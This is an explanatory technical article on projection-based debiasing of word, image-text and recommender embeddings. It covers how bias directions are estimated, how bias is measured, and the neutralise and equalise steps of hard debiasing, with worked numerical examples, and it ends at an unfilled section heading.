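# Projection-based debiasing of embeddings: removing all or part of a bias direction

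## Embeddings, group bias and the idea of projection

Projection-based debiasing is a method for reducing the influence of a protected attribute on software that uses embeddings. A protected attribute is a trait, such as gender, race or age, that should not improperly affect a system's results. An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a word, document, image or person so that similar things lie close together. Embeddings associated with different social groups often differ along one direction. The method estimates that direction and subtracts each embedding's component along it, either completely (full removal, or hard debiasing) or in part (partial removal, or soft debiasing). The subtraction is easy to compute, but it is much harder to know what other information lies along the direction and whether removing it leads to fairer treatment for anyone.

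### Embeddings as points in space

Word embeddings are learned from text alone. A training algorithm adjusts each word's vector according to the words around it, so words with similar surroundings end up with similar vectors. One much-studied set, made from Google News articles with word2vec, has 300 numbers for each of 3 million English words and phrases. Newer models embed whole sentences, résumés or pictures, but the geometry works the same way.

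Two numbers per item are enough to show it. Let a search query for a programmer have the embedding q = (0.96, 0.28), and let two people's web pages have the embeddings j = (0.8, 0.6) and m = (0.8, −0.6). To get the dot product of two vectors, multiply them coordinate by coordinate and add up the results:

q·j = 0.96 × 0.8 + 0.28 × 0.6 = 0.936

q·m = 0.96 × 0.8 − 0.28 × 0.6 = 0.600

The length of a vector x, written ‖x‖, is the square root of its dot product with itself. All three vectors here have length 1. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, cos(x, y) = x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖). It depends only on the angle between them, and is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are orthogonal (at right angles), and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For example, (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8) are orthogonal. For vectors of length 1, cosine similarity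 equals the dot product, so a search engine that sorts pages by cosine similarity to the query puts j above m.

### How associations become geometry

Differences between embeddings also carry meaning. In the Google News vectors, man − woman is roughly equal to king − queen, so a program can solve analogy puzzles by subtraction. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) ran the same subtraction on "she" and "he" and got, among other pairs, "she is to nurse as he is to surgeon". At least five of the ten crowd workers who judged that analogy called it a gender stereotype. The analogy came from the news articles used to train the vectors.

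Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for words that are closer to "woman" than to "man", or the reverse, even though their definitions don't specify gender. This excludes words like "brother", which should be closer to "man". Closeness to "woman" alone is not a sign of bias. "Nurse", for example, is also fairly close to "man", since all three words refer to people.

Suppose that the second coordinate in the example above records association with men (positive) or women (negative), that j is John's page and that m is Mary's. Both pages score 0.8 for programming. The query has a slight male association because the training text did, and that association alone ranks John's page above Mary's. Bolukbasi and colleagues described the same hypothetical case for a university directory with 127 nearly identical pages of doctoral students, where a search engine that used word embeddings would tend to rank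 a John above a Mary.

Hiring tools can have this structure too. In the pipeline that *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) examines, a model embeds the job posting and every résumé, and the n résumés with the highest cosine similarity to the posting go on to the next stage. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) audited that step with 554 résumés, 571 job descriptions and three embedding models, putting different names at the top of otherwise identical résumés. The models significantly favoured White-associated names in 85.1% of tests and female-associated names in 11.1%. Résumés from the right occupation scored on average only 0.0437 higher than those from the wrong one, so a small change in score caused by a name could plausibly reorder a list. The exact percentages deserve some caution because the race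 favoured in most tests could change when Wilson and Caliskan changed how they matched names for frequency in ordinary text.

The measured gender bias depends heavily on the language. Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring*, wrote freelancer profiles in a masculine and a feminine version and ranked both against project briefs. In English, where the versions differed by a few pronouns and carried no name signal, every model moved profiles by less than half a place on average. In French, one older model (E5 base) moved profiles by 525 places on average and almost always ranked the masculine version higher. Most of those moves happened far below the ranks a recruiter would read, but when at least one version of a French profile made the top ten, both did in only a fifth of cases. The best-performing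 model in the test, Arctic Embed v2, still moved French profiles by 114 places on average, with hardly any advantage to either form.

### Projection onto a direction

Let b be a vector of length 1 that points along the bias direction. The dot product x·b then measures how far an embedding x extends along b, and the vector (x·b)b is the projection of x onto b, the part of x that lies along that line. Subtract it, and the remainder is orthogonal to b. The general operation subtracts a chosen fraction:

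x' = x − θ(x·b)b

In words: measure the embedding's component along the bias direction, take the fraction θ of it, and subtract that from the embedding. The scaling weight θ runs from 0 to 1. Sugino and Itoh (2025), in *Visualization for interactively adjusting the de-bias effect of word embedding*, use this form, with θ = 0 for no debiasing and θ = 1 for full removal. The effect along b follows in one step. Since b·b = 1,

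x'·b = x·b − θ(x·b)(b·b) = (1 − θ)(x·b),

so a weight of 0.7 leaves 30% of the original component. Everything orthogonal to b stays as it was.

In the two-dimensional example b is (0, 1). Full removal turns the query into (0.96, 0) and both pages into (0.8, 0), so John's and Mary's pages tie. With θ = 0.5 the query becomes (0.96, 0.14) and the pages become (0.8, 0.3) and (0.8, −0.3), which gives dot products of 0.810 and 0.726. John's page still ranks first, but the margin drops from 0.336 to 0.084, a quarter of what it was, because the edit halves the gender component in both the query and the pages. The edited vectors are also shorter than 1, so a system that ranks by cosine has to divide by the new lengths.

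In a real 300-dimensional embedding, the bias direction b is usually a mixture of all 300 coordinates, so there is no single "gender" coordinate to delete. When one direction does not capture the attribute, the same subtraction can be applied to several mutually orthogonal directions, which together span a bias subspace.

In the blog post *Rejecting the gender binary*, Schmidt (2015) used this subtraction to remove the he–she and man–woman directions from word embeddings he had trained on about 14 million reviews of university teachers. The following year, Bolukbasi and colleagues independently developed a fuller method that keeps the gender direction in words that are gendered by definition.

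### Measuring bias inside the embedding

The most common measure is the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, introduced it to reproduce, in word vectors, the results of the Implicit Association Test, a psychological test of the associations people make automatically. WEAT needs four word lists. Two stand for groups, say A₁ (he, man, brother) and A₂ (she, woman, sister), and two for the attributes in question, say W₁ (algebra, geometry) and W₂ (poetry, dance). Each group word a receives a score for how much closer it lies to the first attribute than to the second:

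s(a) = average of cos(a, w) over W₁ − average of cos(a, w) over W₂

The result is an effect size, which Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2025), in *FairLangProc*, a software package of fairness tools, write in this form:

WEAT = (average of s over A₁ − average of s over A₂) / (standard deviation of s over both lists)

A positive value means the male words lean further towards mathematics than the female words do. Zero means the two averages are equal, but there may still be plenty of bias in words outside the lists. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, also warn that WEAT is sensitive to the choice of words and to how often they occur in the training text.

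A probe is a more demanding test. It is a classifier trained to predict the protected attribute from the embeddings, and its accuracy on new examples indicates how much group information they still hold. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, tried this with nine embedding models on a synthetic set of 24,000 CVs, half men and half women, so that guessing would score 0.5. On the original biographies the classifiers reached accuracies between 0.969 and 0.995. Scrubbing out names, pronouns and titles brought that down to between 0.745 and 0.802, still far above chance. (The classifiers also received structured fields such as education and experience, so the text need not account for all of the remainder.)

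### Measuring bias in decisions

Other measures ignore the vectors and look at what a downstream model, meaning a classifier, ranker or generator that takes the embeddings as input, does to people. Demographic parity holds when the model selects the same share of each group. The gap is

P(selected | group 1) − P(selected | group 2),

though some researchers report a ratio instead. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys trained scoring models on deliberately gender-biased hiring scores and computed the ratio of women to men among the 100 highest-scoring candidates. With one standard set of word vectors, GloVe, and unscrubbed biographies, it was 0.235, which works out at 19 women and 81 men.

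The true-positive-rate gap takes qualifications into account. The true-positive rate, also known as recall, is the share of qualified people whom the model selects, and the gap is the difference between groups:

P(selected | qualified, group 1) − P(selected | qualified, group 2)

A hiring system with a large gap rejects a larger share of qualified women than of qualified men, or the reverse. The same GloVe model found 98.0% of the men who belonged in the top 100 and 35.3% of the women who did, a gap of 0.627.

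These two measures can disagree. A system might select equal shares of men and women but pass over the stronger candidates in one group, and only the true-positive rate would show the difference. Calculating that rate requires a reliable record of who was qualified. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys had one because their synthetic dataset includes unbiased scores, but an employer with years of past hiring decisions usually doesn't.

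### Whether one predicts the other

*A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Stańczak and Augenstein, 2021) distinguishes representational harm, such as stereotyped associations, from allocational harm, the unjust distribution of opportunities and resources. This matches the distinction between vectors and decisions. Researchers call measures of bias in the embedding intrinsic and measures of bias in the application extrinsic. Much of the early work on debiasing assumed that lowering intrinsic bias would also lower extrinsic bias.

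Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested that assumption. They trained word embeddings, decreased and increased their bias, and after each change measured both WEAT and the gaps between groups in a system built on the embeddings. Across hundreds of models in English and Spanish, the two measures had a moderately high correlation in a handful of conditions, but no correlation or a negative one in most. They left out projection because they expected it to change WEAT scores without changing downstream bias, so the result does not directly test the method, but it gives little support for relying on WEAT alone.

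A fair objection to that experiment is that it paired one of its word tests, about boys, girls and school subjects, with an application test about men, women and occupations. Measures of different biases have no particular reason to correlate. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, repeated the work with word lists drawn from the application data. Some correlations rose to moderate or high, but others stayed close to zero, so the mismatch explains only part of the original finding.

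Bias in an embedding is more closely tied to bias in the results when the system does no further training on the embedding. Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025), in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, studied models that place images and text in one shared space and retrieve one from the other by similarity. Bias in the space and bias in the retrieved items had an average rank correlation of 0.83 over 114 analyses. Some of that correlation probably arises because both measures depend on the same similarities, but Ghate and colleagues respond that its strength differs markedly between social groups, which would not happen if the two measures were simply identical. In résumé search and similar ranking tasks, editing the embedding therefore affects the outcome directly. A classifier trained on biased labels, however, can relearn the bias from them, so whether the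 edit helped can only be judged from the classifier's decisions.

### Where the method applies, and why people edit stored vectors

Projection was first used on single-word vectors, but it requires only vectors and a direction. *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (2026) applies it to contextual embeddings, in which a word's vector depends on the sentence around it. The aim is to remove grammatical gender, which even inanimate nouns have in many languages, while keeping the gender information that is part of a word's meaning. *CatRAG* (2026) projects a language model's input embedding matrix, the table that holds a vector for each word or word fragment. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) deals with debiasing image-text embeddings after training and checks whether a neutral caption such as "a person in a suit"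 retrieves mostly images of one gender. The same formula also works on user vectors in recommender systems and on embeddings of the nodes in a graph, such as the members of a social network.

Projection is appealing largely because it takes little computation and works on embeddings that are already trained. A company that trains its own embeddings can rebalance the training text, as Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues note, whereas a small firm that downloads ready-made ones can only edit them afterwards. Editing a vector of 300 numbers takes about 600 multiplications. It doesn't require access to the model that produced the vector, which matters when the model is behind a paid interface, as two of the nine in the recruitment study were. Trying another value of θ requires another pass over the stored vectors and retraining any downstream classifier that learned from the old ones.

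## Estimating the bias direction

The subtraction x' = x − θ(x·b)b uses a bias direction b that has to be estimated from examples. If the estimate points partly towards another attribute, such as age or formality, the subtraction removes some of that attribute too and leaves part of the protected attribute behind. The five common procedures differ mainly in the examples they need: one pair of words, a list of pairs, two groups of names or people, a large set of labelled embeddings, or a few text prompts.

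### One pair of words

Take two words whose meanings differ mainly in the attribute, subtract one vector from the other, and divide by the length of the result:

b = (she − he) / ‖she − he‖

When b points from "he" to "she", a positive x·b means that x leans towards "she". This method requires only two common words, but it assumes that they differ in no other important way, which is often false. "Man" is also a verb ("man the station"), an exclamation ("oh man!") and an old word for humanity, so woman − man also reflects those uses. Bolukbasi and colleagues used she − he to score occupations because both words are frequent and have fewer other senses.

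Another test used ten candidate pairs to classify words that crowd workers had suggested, 100 of them gendered by definition (waitress, menswear) and 100 by stereotype (sewing, football). A word counted as correctly classified if it lay closer to the right member of the pair. She–he correctly classified 92% of the definitional words and 89% of the stereotypical ones. The figures were 84% and 75% for female–male, and 75% and 87% for Mary–John, so the pair of names was more accurate on stereotypes than on definitions.

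Those averages hide a lot of disagreement about individual words. Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, scored 320 professions with each of the same ten pairs. One of their measures is x·b. They treated each pair as an annotator who labels each profession male or female, and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Kappa was 0.42. Only about a quarter of the professions got the same sign from all ten pairs. For example, "surgeon" was male by she–he but female by woman–man.

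Some of these sign changes are harmless, since a profession with a score close to zero can change sign after a tiny shift. But 66% of the switches from one pair to another also moved a profession's score by at least one standard deviation. Capitalization mattered too, and on a closely related measure, the agreement between gal–guy and Gal–Guy was 0.03, barely better than chance.

### Many pairs and their principal component

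Combining several pairs should average out the peculiarities of each. Bolukbasi and colleagues used all ten of their candidates: three pairs of pronouns (she–he, her–his and herself–himself), two of family words (mother–father and daughter–son), four of general words for the sexes (woman–man, girl–boy, gal–guy and female–male) and one of first names (Mary–John). Their procedure has three steps:

1. For each pair of vectors xᵢ and yᵢ, compute the midpoint μᵢ = (xᵢ + yᵢ)/2 and subtract it from both.
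2. Multiply each centred vector by its own transpose, which gives a matrix. Average the two matrices of each pair and add up the results: C = Σᵢ ½[(xᵢ − μᵢ)(xᵢ − μᵢ)ᵀ + (yᵢ − μᵢ)(yᵢ − μᵢ)ᵀ].
3. Take as b the eigenvector of C with the largest eigenvalue, also known as the top principal component.

The formula is simpler than it looks. Write dᵢ = xᵢ − yᵢ for the difference of a pair. The two centred vectors are then dᵢ/2 and −dᵢ/2, so C = ¼ Σᵢ dᵢdᵢᵀ, and b is the unit vector that makes

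Σᵢ (dᵢ·b)²

as large as possible. It is the line along which the pairs differ most in total. Dev and Phillips (2019), in *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors*, get their direction by stacking the differences dᵢ into a matrix and taking its top singular vector, which for pairs amounts to the same thing.

Suppose two pairs have the differences (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, 0.8). Both have the same gender component, 0.8 on the second coordinate, and a component specific to each pair on the first. The squared coordinates sum to 0.72 on the first axis and 1.28 on the second, so b = (0, 1), which accounts for 1.28/2.00 = 64% of the total.

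Standard software for principal component analysis (PCA) can return the wrong direction if its inputs are the differences themselves, because most routines begin by subtracting the average of their inputs. Here that average is (0, 0.8), which is the gender part. Subtracting it leaves (0.6, 0) and (−0.6, 0), so the routine returns (1, 0), at right angles to the correct answer. Centring each pair on its own mean avoids this error.

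The method needs a list of true counterparts, and it assumes that the attribute is the main thing they have in common. How the words are paired also matters. *[Re] Badder Seeds* (2022), a reproduction study, compares a subspace from correctly ordered gender pairs with one from shuffled pairs. After shuffling, "she" and "his" were the two highest-ranked words, although they should be at opposite ends of the ranking. The study also found that measured bias was highly inconsistent between word lists that different papers had used for the same category. Some listed words were also missing from some of the embeddings, which removes a pair without warning.

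Researchers call such lists seed words, and often copy them from earlier papers. Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, gathered the seeds used in previous work and found little guidance on how to choose them. They point out that seeds have their own social biases and linguistic features, which affect the resulting measurements, and that researchers often reuse a list made for one context in another. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) concludes that the usual short lists leave so much uncertainty that there is usually no strong reason to claim systematic bias. That study concerns measures of bias rather than the direction b, but ten pairs in 300 dimensions are a small sample for either purpose. It found noticeable differences at the level of individual words only for gender, so gender is probably the easiest case.

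### Differences between group averages

Race has no equivalent of she–he, and neither does age, but first names often signal one or the other. Dev and Phillips therefore average over names. Let s be the average vector of ten common women's names and m the average of ten common men's names. Then

b = (s − m) / ‖s − m‖

The names don't have to be paired, which is an advantage because Mary is no more the opposite of John than of William. Dev and Phillips picked names from the 100,000 most frequent words in a set of GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia, and avoided ones with another common meaning, such as Hope. The method assumes that everything else about the names, such as age, nationality and famous bearers, balances out between the two lists.

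This is hard to arrange, as their own lists show. Carolina and Victoria, on the women's list, are also places, and Jackson and Scott, on the men's, are also surnames. John, William and Mary also appear on the list that represents old age. The age associations of these names partly cancel in the gender direction, because both sides include old-fashioned names. But the age direction may include some gender, because the "aged" list has five women's and five men's names, while the "youth" list has five men's names, two women's names and three that either sex uses (Taylor, Jamie and Aubrey).

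The race lists avoid that problem because each group has eight men's and four women's names. However, many Hispanic names are rarer in Wikipedia than European-American ones and therefore have poorer vectors, so Dev and Phillips favoured those that occur most often. The words closest to the resulting direction include "latino" and "hispanic", which suggests that it captures the intended concept. "Drugs" and "illegal" are also close to it.

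The same formula works for people. Islam, Keya and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Fair Collaborative Filtering*, average the embeddings of a recommender system's female users and of its male users, then subtract one average from the other. Zeng, Islam and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Representation Learning for Heterogeneous Information Networks*, first scale each group's average to length 1, which changes the result. With the plain difference, full removal makes the two averages coincide, because the difference between them lies entirely along b. If the averages are (0.9, 0.3) and (0.6, −0.2), scaling them first gives b = (0, 1), and removal leaves (0.9, 0) and (0.6, 0), which still differ.

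A more serious problem is that user averages include every ordinary difference in taste. Islam and colleagues give the example of liking the Barbie page on Facebook, which may correlate with being female and with not studying computer science. Averaging cannot separate gender from such interests, so b contains both. One remedy is to compare groups that are otherwise similar. For merchants in different cities, *The Geometry of Distributed Representations* (Dev, 2020) compared a location direction computed from randomly chosen merchants with one computed from merchants selected after grouping them by price and volume. For users, the equivalent would be to match women and men on activity or occupation before averaging, though this also requires deciding which differences count as legitimate.

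### The weights of a classifier

With enough labelled embeddings, a linear classifier can find the direction.

1. Collect embeddings xᵢ with labels yᵢ, +1 for one group and −1 for the other.
2. Fit a classifier that predicts the group from the sign of w·x + c. A common choice, the linear support vector classifier, picks the weights w and the constant c that minimise ½‖w‖² + λ Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + c)). The sum penalises examples that fall on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it, and λ sets how heavily.
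3. Set b = w/‖w‖.

Moving an embedding along b changes the classifier's score fastest, and moving it at right angles to b does not change the score. The method needs far more data than a list of pairs provides, and it assumes that a flat boundary separates the groups reasonably well. With few examples in many dimensions, the classifier can fit chance patterns in the sample.

Even with plenty of data, the direction that best predicts a group generally differs from the direction of the average difference. Suppose that women and men differ by 1 on average on each of two unrelated coordinates, but that the first coordinate has four times the variance of the second within each group. The difference of averages points along (1, 1). A classifier that accounts for the variance within groups, such as linear discriminant analysis, gives the second coordinate four times the weight, so w points along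 (1, 4). Although the cosine between the two directions is 0.86, removing the classifier's direction leaves 51% of the gap between the averages. A new classifier can use what remains, so some methods repeat the fitting and removal many times.

Labels limit both this method and the group averages. Zeng and colleagues had to leave out Facebook users who had not given a binary gender, and could not study the effect on non-binary users in either of their datasets. A direction estimated from two labels describes the difference between those two groups, so debiasing with it may or may not help people outside them.

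### Text prompts in image-text models

Models such as CLIP place pictures and captions in one space, so a caption can supply the direction for both. Lian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees*, start from a neutral prompt such as "a photo of a doctor" and have a language model write a version for each group. The text encoder turns "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor" into vectors pₘ and p_f, and the direction is

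b = (p_f − pₘ) / ‖p_f − pₘ‖

For n groups, subtracting the first group's vector from each of the others gives vectors that span a bias subspace of at most n − 1 dimensions. For example, two genders combined with two skin tones make four groups and up to three directions.

No labelled pictures are necessary. The method assumes, however, that the difference between two captions runs along the same line as the difference between pictures of women and men, and a picture contains clothing and hair that the caption does not mention. Wording also matters, since "man", "gentleman" and "boy" have different connotations. Lian and colleagues therefore ask the language model for several phrasings, such as "a photo of a masculine doctor", and average their vectors with that of the basic prompt. They tested this by searching the Flickr30K collection of captioned photographs and measuring how far the top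 1,000 results over-represented one gender. The score was 20.3 for unmodified CLIP, 13.4 with directions from the basic prompts alone, 14.1 with the alternative phrasings alone and 11.8 with both. (These figures come from a closed-form method that keeps part of the component.)

Some earlier methods used the same prompts but made a mistake in the geometry. They removed the whole span of pₘ and p_f instead of their difference. Write the two prompts as

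pₘ = c + g and p_f = c − g,

where c is what they share (a photo of a doctor) and g is half their difference. Both c and g lie in the span, because (pₘ + p_f)/2 = c. Projecting it out removes the doctor along with the gender.

Removing the span of pₘ and p_f removes what they share as well as how they differ. Suppose embeddings have three coordinates, where the first represents "doctor", the second gender and the third everything else in a picture. Let pₘ = (0.8, 0.6, 0) and p_f = (0.8, −0.6, 0). A picture of a male doctor in a corridor might be (0.6, 0.48, 0.64). Removing the difference direction gives (0.6, 0, 0.64), which loses only the gender coordinate. Removing the span gives (0, 0, 0.64), which loses the doctor coordinate too and keeps only the corridor.

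Removing the whole span of pₘ and p_f is also unnecessary. Fairness in this sense requires only that the edited embedding u be equally similar to both prompts, u·pₘ = u·p_f, which is the single condition u·(pₘ − p_f) = 0. Removing the span makes both similarities zero.

Lian and colleagues compared their method with Orth-Proj, an earlier method that projects out the span. On the COCO image collection, unmodified CLIP placed the correct picture among the first five results for 83.8% of captions. This recall fell to 81.1% with their method and to 74.5% with Orth-Proj, which also did not reduce the group imbalance on COCO. The comparison exaggerates the effect of the span error, because Orth-Proj edits only the text embeddings, while the newer method edits both text and image embeddings and keeps part of the component. Still, given the geometry, projecting out the span should reduce recall.

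Prompts make it possible to estimate the bias direction without labels, but testing still requires them. The image datasets in this study record gender as annotators perceived it, and Lian and colleagues state that their attributes do not correspond to anyone's self-identification. A good result on these labels means that the system treats people perceived as women much like people perceived as men. This may be the relevant comparison for images, since a model also has only appearance to work from, but the labels can be wrong about any particular person.

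### How far the methods agree

Dev and Phillips compared their name-based gender direction with one from word pairs in the same embedding and got a dot product of 0.809. Two random directions in 300 dimensions typically have a dot product within about 0.06 of zero, so the two gender directions are clearly related. But they are still 36 degrees apart. If a vector points exactly along the pair-based direction, fully removing the name-based direction leaves 1 − 0.809² = 35% of its component along the pair-based one.

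In their tests, each direction worked best on the kind of word it was estimated from. They ranked professions by similarity to an average female vector and to an average male vector, then computed the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means they are identical. Removing the pair-based direction gave a correlation of 0.996 when the averages came from gendered words and 0.935 when they came from names. Removing the name-based direction gave 0.943 for gendered words and 0.999 for names.

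Beattie, Lin and colleagues (2023) report a more extensive comparison from Spotify in *Evaluation Framework for Understanding Sensitive Attribute Association Bias in Latent Factor Recommendation*. They trained a podcast recommender twice, with and without the user's gender as an input, and sampled 9,500 women and 9,500 men. For each version, they computed five bias directions: the difference between the women's and men's average embeddings, a PCA direction from randomly paired women and men, and three classifier directions. They trained one classifier on 12,000 random users and the other two on the 5,000 or 400 users whose embeddings lay closest to the average-difference direction, at either end.

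| Direction | Test accuracy, gender used in training | Test accuracy, gender left out | Cosine with average difference, gender used | Cosine with average difference, gender left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, 12,000 random users | 99.3% | 82.9% | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Classifier, 5,000 most gender-typical users | 96.4% | 81.5% | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Classifier, 400 most gender-typical users | 96.0% | 73.6% | 0.98 | 0.38 |
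| PCA, randomly paired users | – | – | 0.03 | 0.06 |

Although gender was not among the recommender's inputs, a classifier could still recover it from the embeddings for about 83% of users (Beattie and colleagues also give the figure as 82.2%), presumably because the embeddings reflect what users listen to.

The first row gives the fairest comparison of methods, and its cosines of 0.79 and 0.89 are close to the 0.809 for words. The values of 0.98 and 0.99 are weaker evidence of agreement than they seem, because the users for those two classifiers were selected using the average difference. When gender was no longer an input, 400 users were too few, and the cosine fell to 0.38.

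PCA failed completely because each pair matched a random woman with a random man. Their difference contains the average gender difference plus every other difference between the two people. If people's tastes vary more than the genders differ, the top component describes taste. A routine that subtracts the average difference first would fail in the same way. With "she" and "he", most of the other content cancels because the words are counterparts.

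The choice of direction can reverse a conclusion. Beattie and colleagues used each direction to measure how strongly true-crime podcasts lean towards female users. When they left gender out of training, the score rose from 0.132 to 0.182 using the direction from the classifier trained on random users, but fell from 0.138 to 0.129 using the average-difference direction. They recommend trying several directions, and these results make it hard to justify reporting only one.

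### Checks before use

For directions made from pairs, the usual first check is the singular-value spectrum. Scale each difference dᵢ to length 1, stack the differences into a matrix and compute its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …. The share of the total that component k explains is

σₖ² / Σⱼ σⱼ²

The first component would explain 100% of the variance if the ten differences all pointed the same way, and each component would explain 10% if they were all at right angles. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that one component explained the majority of the variance in their ten pairs. For comparison, they averaged the results over 1,000 draws of ten random unit vectors in 300 dimensions, and the variance explained fell only gradually from one component to the next.

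Random unit vectors are an easy baseline to beat, because real word vectors have structure of their own. Dev and Phillips also compared gendered pairs with pairs of real words. They projected the whole vocabulary onto the space spanned by ten gender difference vectors and found that the first singular value was almost twice the second. With pairs of random words, there was no significant drop from the first value to the second. With pairs of one gendered and one random word, such as chair–woman, the drop was smaller but still clear. A dominant first value therefore shows that the pairs share something, but identifying it requires looking at the words with the highest and lowest x·b. The spectrum can also show that one direction is not enough, as when Dev and Phillips swapped the gendered words throughout the training text, retrained the embedding, and found two prominent components.

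Resampling tests whether the direction depends on a few examples. Each of a few hundred rounds draws as many pairs, names or people as in the original sample, with replacement, and estimates b again. The new estimate is compared with the original by the absolute value of their dot product, because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary. Values that often fall below about 0.8 would mean that the direction changes more from sample to sample than it does between estimates from names and from word pairs.

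A stricter test is to retrain the embedding as well. *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures* (2021) uses 32 embeddings, differing only in random seed, for each combination of three text collections and two training algorithms. Separately trained embeddings have different axes, so their bias directions can't be compared directly, but the scores x·b for a fixed list of words can.

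Beattie and colleagues propose three significance tests for directions made from people. The tests require that the two groups differ in their cosines with b, that group members relate to b differently than they do to a random vector, and that they relate to b differently than random vectors do. The PCA direction passed two tests and failed the third. Every other direction passed all three, including the one from 400 users, whose cosine was 0.38, so the tests can help rule out a useless direction but not choose the best one.

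Testing on held-out users does reveal that the direction is weak. With gender left out of the recommender, the classifier trained on 400 users was right for 95.9% of its training examples but 73.6% of the test users, while the one trained on 12,000 random users was right for 82.9% of both. Directions in word embeddings can likewise be tested on held-out words. Dev and Phillips estimated their race and age directions from half of the names, computed the WEAT score on the other half, and averaged the scores over three such splits. Projection reduced the score for European-American and African-American names from 1.803 to 0.425, and for European-American and Hispanic names from 1.461 to 0.480. The score for age fell only from 0.915 to 0.704. Either five names per group are too few to find the age direction, or age does not lie along a single direction.

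## Removing the whole component along one direction

Full removal sets θ to 1, so the general formula becomes x' = x − (x·b)b. A complete method must also specify which words to edit and how to treat words like "mother", whose gender is part of their meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues developed a procedure that addresses both questions and named it hard debiasing. Dev and Phillips later dropped most of that procedure and applied the projection to every word.

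### Neutralise and renormalise

Hard debiasing starts from a list of words that should carry no gender, such as "nurse" and "engineer". Each of them gets a new vector:

x' = (x − (x·b)b) / ‖x − (x·b)b‖

The numerator neutralises the word by removing its component along b. The division renormalises the result to length 1, since Bolukbasi and colleagues use vectors of that length throughout.

For a worked example, let

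b = (1, 0, 0), nurse = (0.48, 0.64, 0.60), engineer = (−0.36, 0.48, 0.80).

Both words have length 1. With b pointing towards "she", nurse leans female and engineer leans male. Their cosine similarity is −0.173 + 0.307 + 0.480 = 0.614, where the negative term comes from gender. Neutralising gives (0, 0.64, 0.60), with length 0.877, and (0, 0.48, 0.80), with length 0.933. Dividing by those lengths gives

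nurse' = (0, 0.730, 0.684) and engineer' = (0, 0.514, 0.857),

and a cosine similarity of 0.962. About half of the increase comes from losing the negative term, which raises the dot product to 0.787, and the other half from renormalising.

Real word vectors change far less than the example vector for nurse, which has 23% of its squared length along b. In the Google News vectors, the average absolute cosine between b and 327 occupation words was 0.08. A word with that value has 0.6% of its squared length along b.

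Bolukbasi and colleagues also used the before-and-after comparison to estimate how much of the similarity between two words is due to gender:

β(x, y) = (x·y − x'·y') / (x·y)

For "nurse" and "engineer", β is −0.57, which is negative because removing the gender component made the two words more similar. For "receptionist" and "softball" it was 0.67, so the edit removed two thirds of their similarity. Before the edit, the five occupations furthest towards "softball" on the line from "football" to "softball" included receptionist, registered nurse and waitress. Afterwards, infielder, major leaguer and investigator replaced them, although bookkeeper stayed in the top five.

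Dev and Phillips advise against renormalising because a vector's length carries information about how reliable the embedding is. *Double-Hard Debias* (2020), which extends the 2016 method, also found renormalising unnecessary.

### Equalise the pairs

A neutralised word can still be closer to one member of a gendered pair than to the other, because the two members usually differ in more than gender. For example, if grandmother = (0.8, 0.6, 0) and grandfather = (−0.6, 0.8, 0), the original nurse vector has a similarity of 0.768 to grandmother and 0.224 to grandfather. After neutralising and renormalising, the similarities are 0.438 and 0.584, so nurse is now closer to grandfather.

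The equalise step removes such differences. For a pair e₁ and e₂:

1. Take the midpoint, μ = (e₁ + e₂)/2.
2. Remove its component along b, which gives ν = μ − (μ·b)b. Both words will share this part.
3. Place the two words on either side of ν, at equal distances along b:

e' = ν ± √(1 − ‖ν‖²) b

The word with the larger component along b gets the plus sign, and the square root gives both new vectors a length of 1. In the example, μ = (0.1, 0.7, 0) and ν = (0, 0.7, 0), so grandmother becomes (0.714, 0.7, 0) and grandfather becomes (−0.714, 0.7, 0). Nurse' has a similarity of 0.511 to each.

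This works for every neutralised word and every equalised pair. The difference between the two members of a pair lies entirely along b, and a neutralised word is at right angles to b, so it has the same dot product with both members. Since all the vectors have length 1, it is also the same distance from both.

The signs in step 3 depend on each word's position relative to the midpoint because both words in a pair can have components with the same sign. In the Google News vectors, "male" and "female" both have positive components along the gender direction, perhaps because news articles use "male" in phrases like "male nurse". If the procedure only rescaled each word's own component, the two words would end up with identical vectors, and analogies such as father : male :: mother : female would fail.

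Equalising also deletes differences that someone may want to keep. English speakers can "grandfather" a regulation but not "grandmother" it, and a language model that uses equalised vectors loses that distinction. For such cases, Bolukbasi and colleagues propose a soft algorithm that moves the vectors less.

### Choosing the words to neutralise

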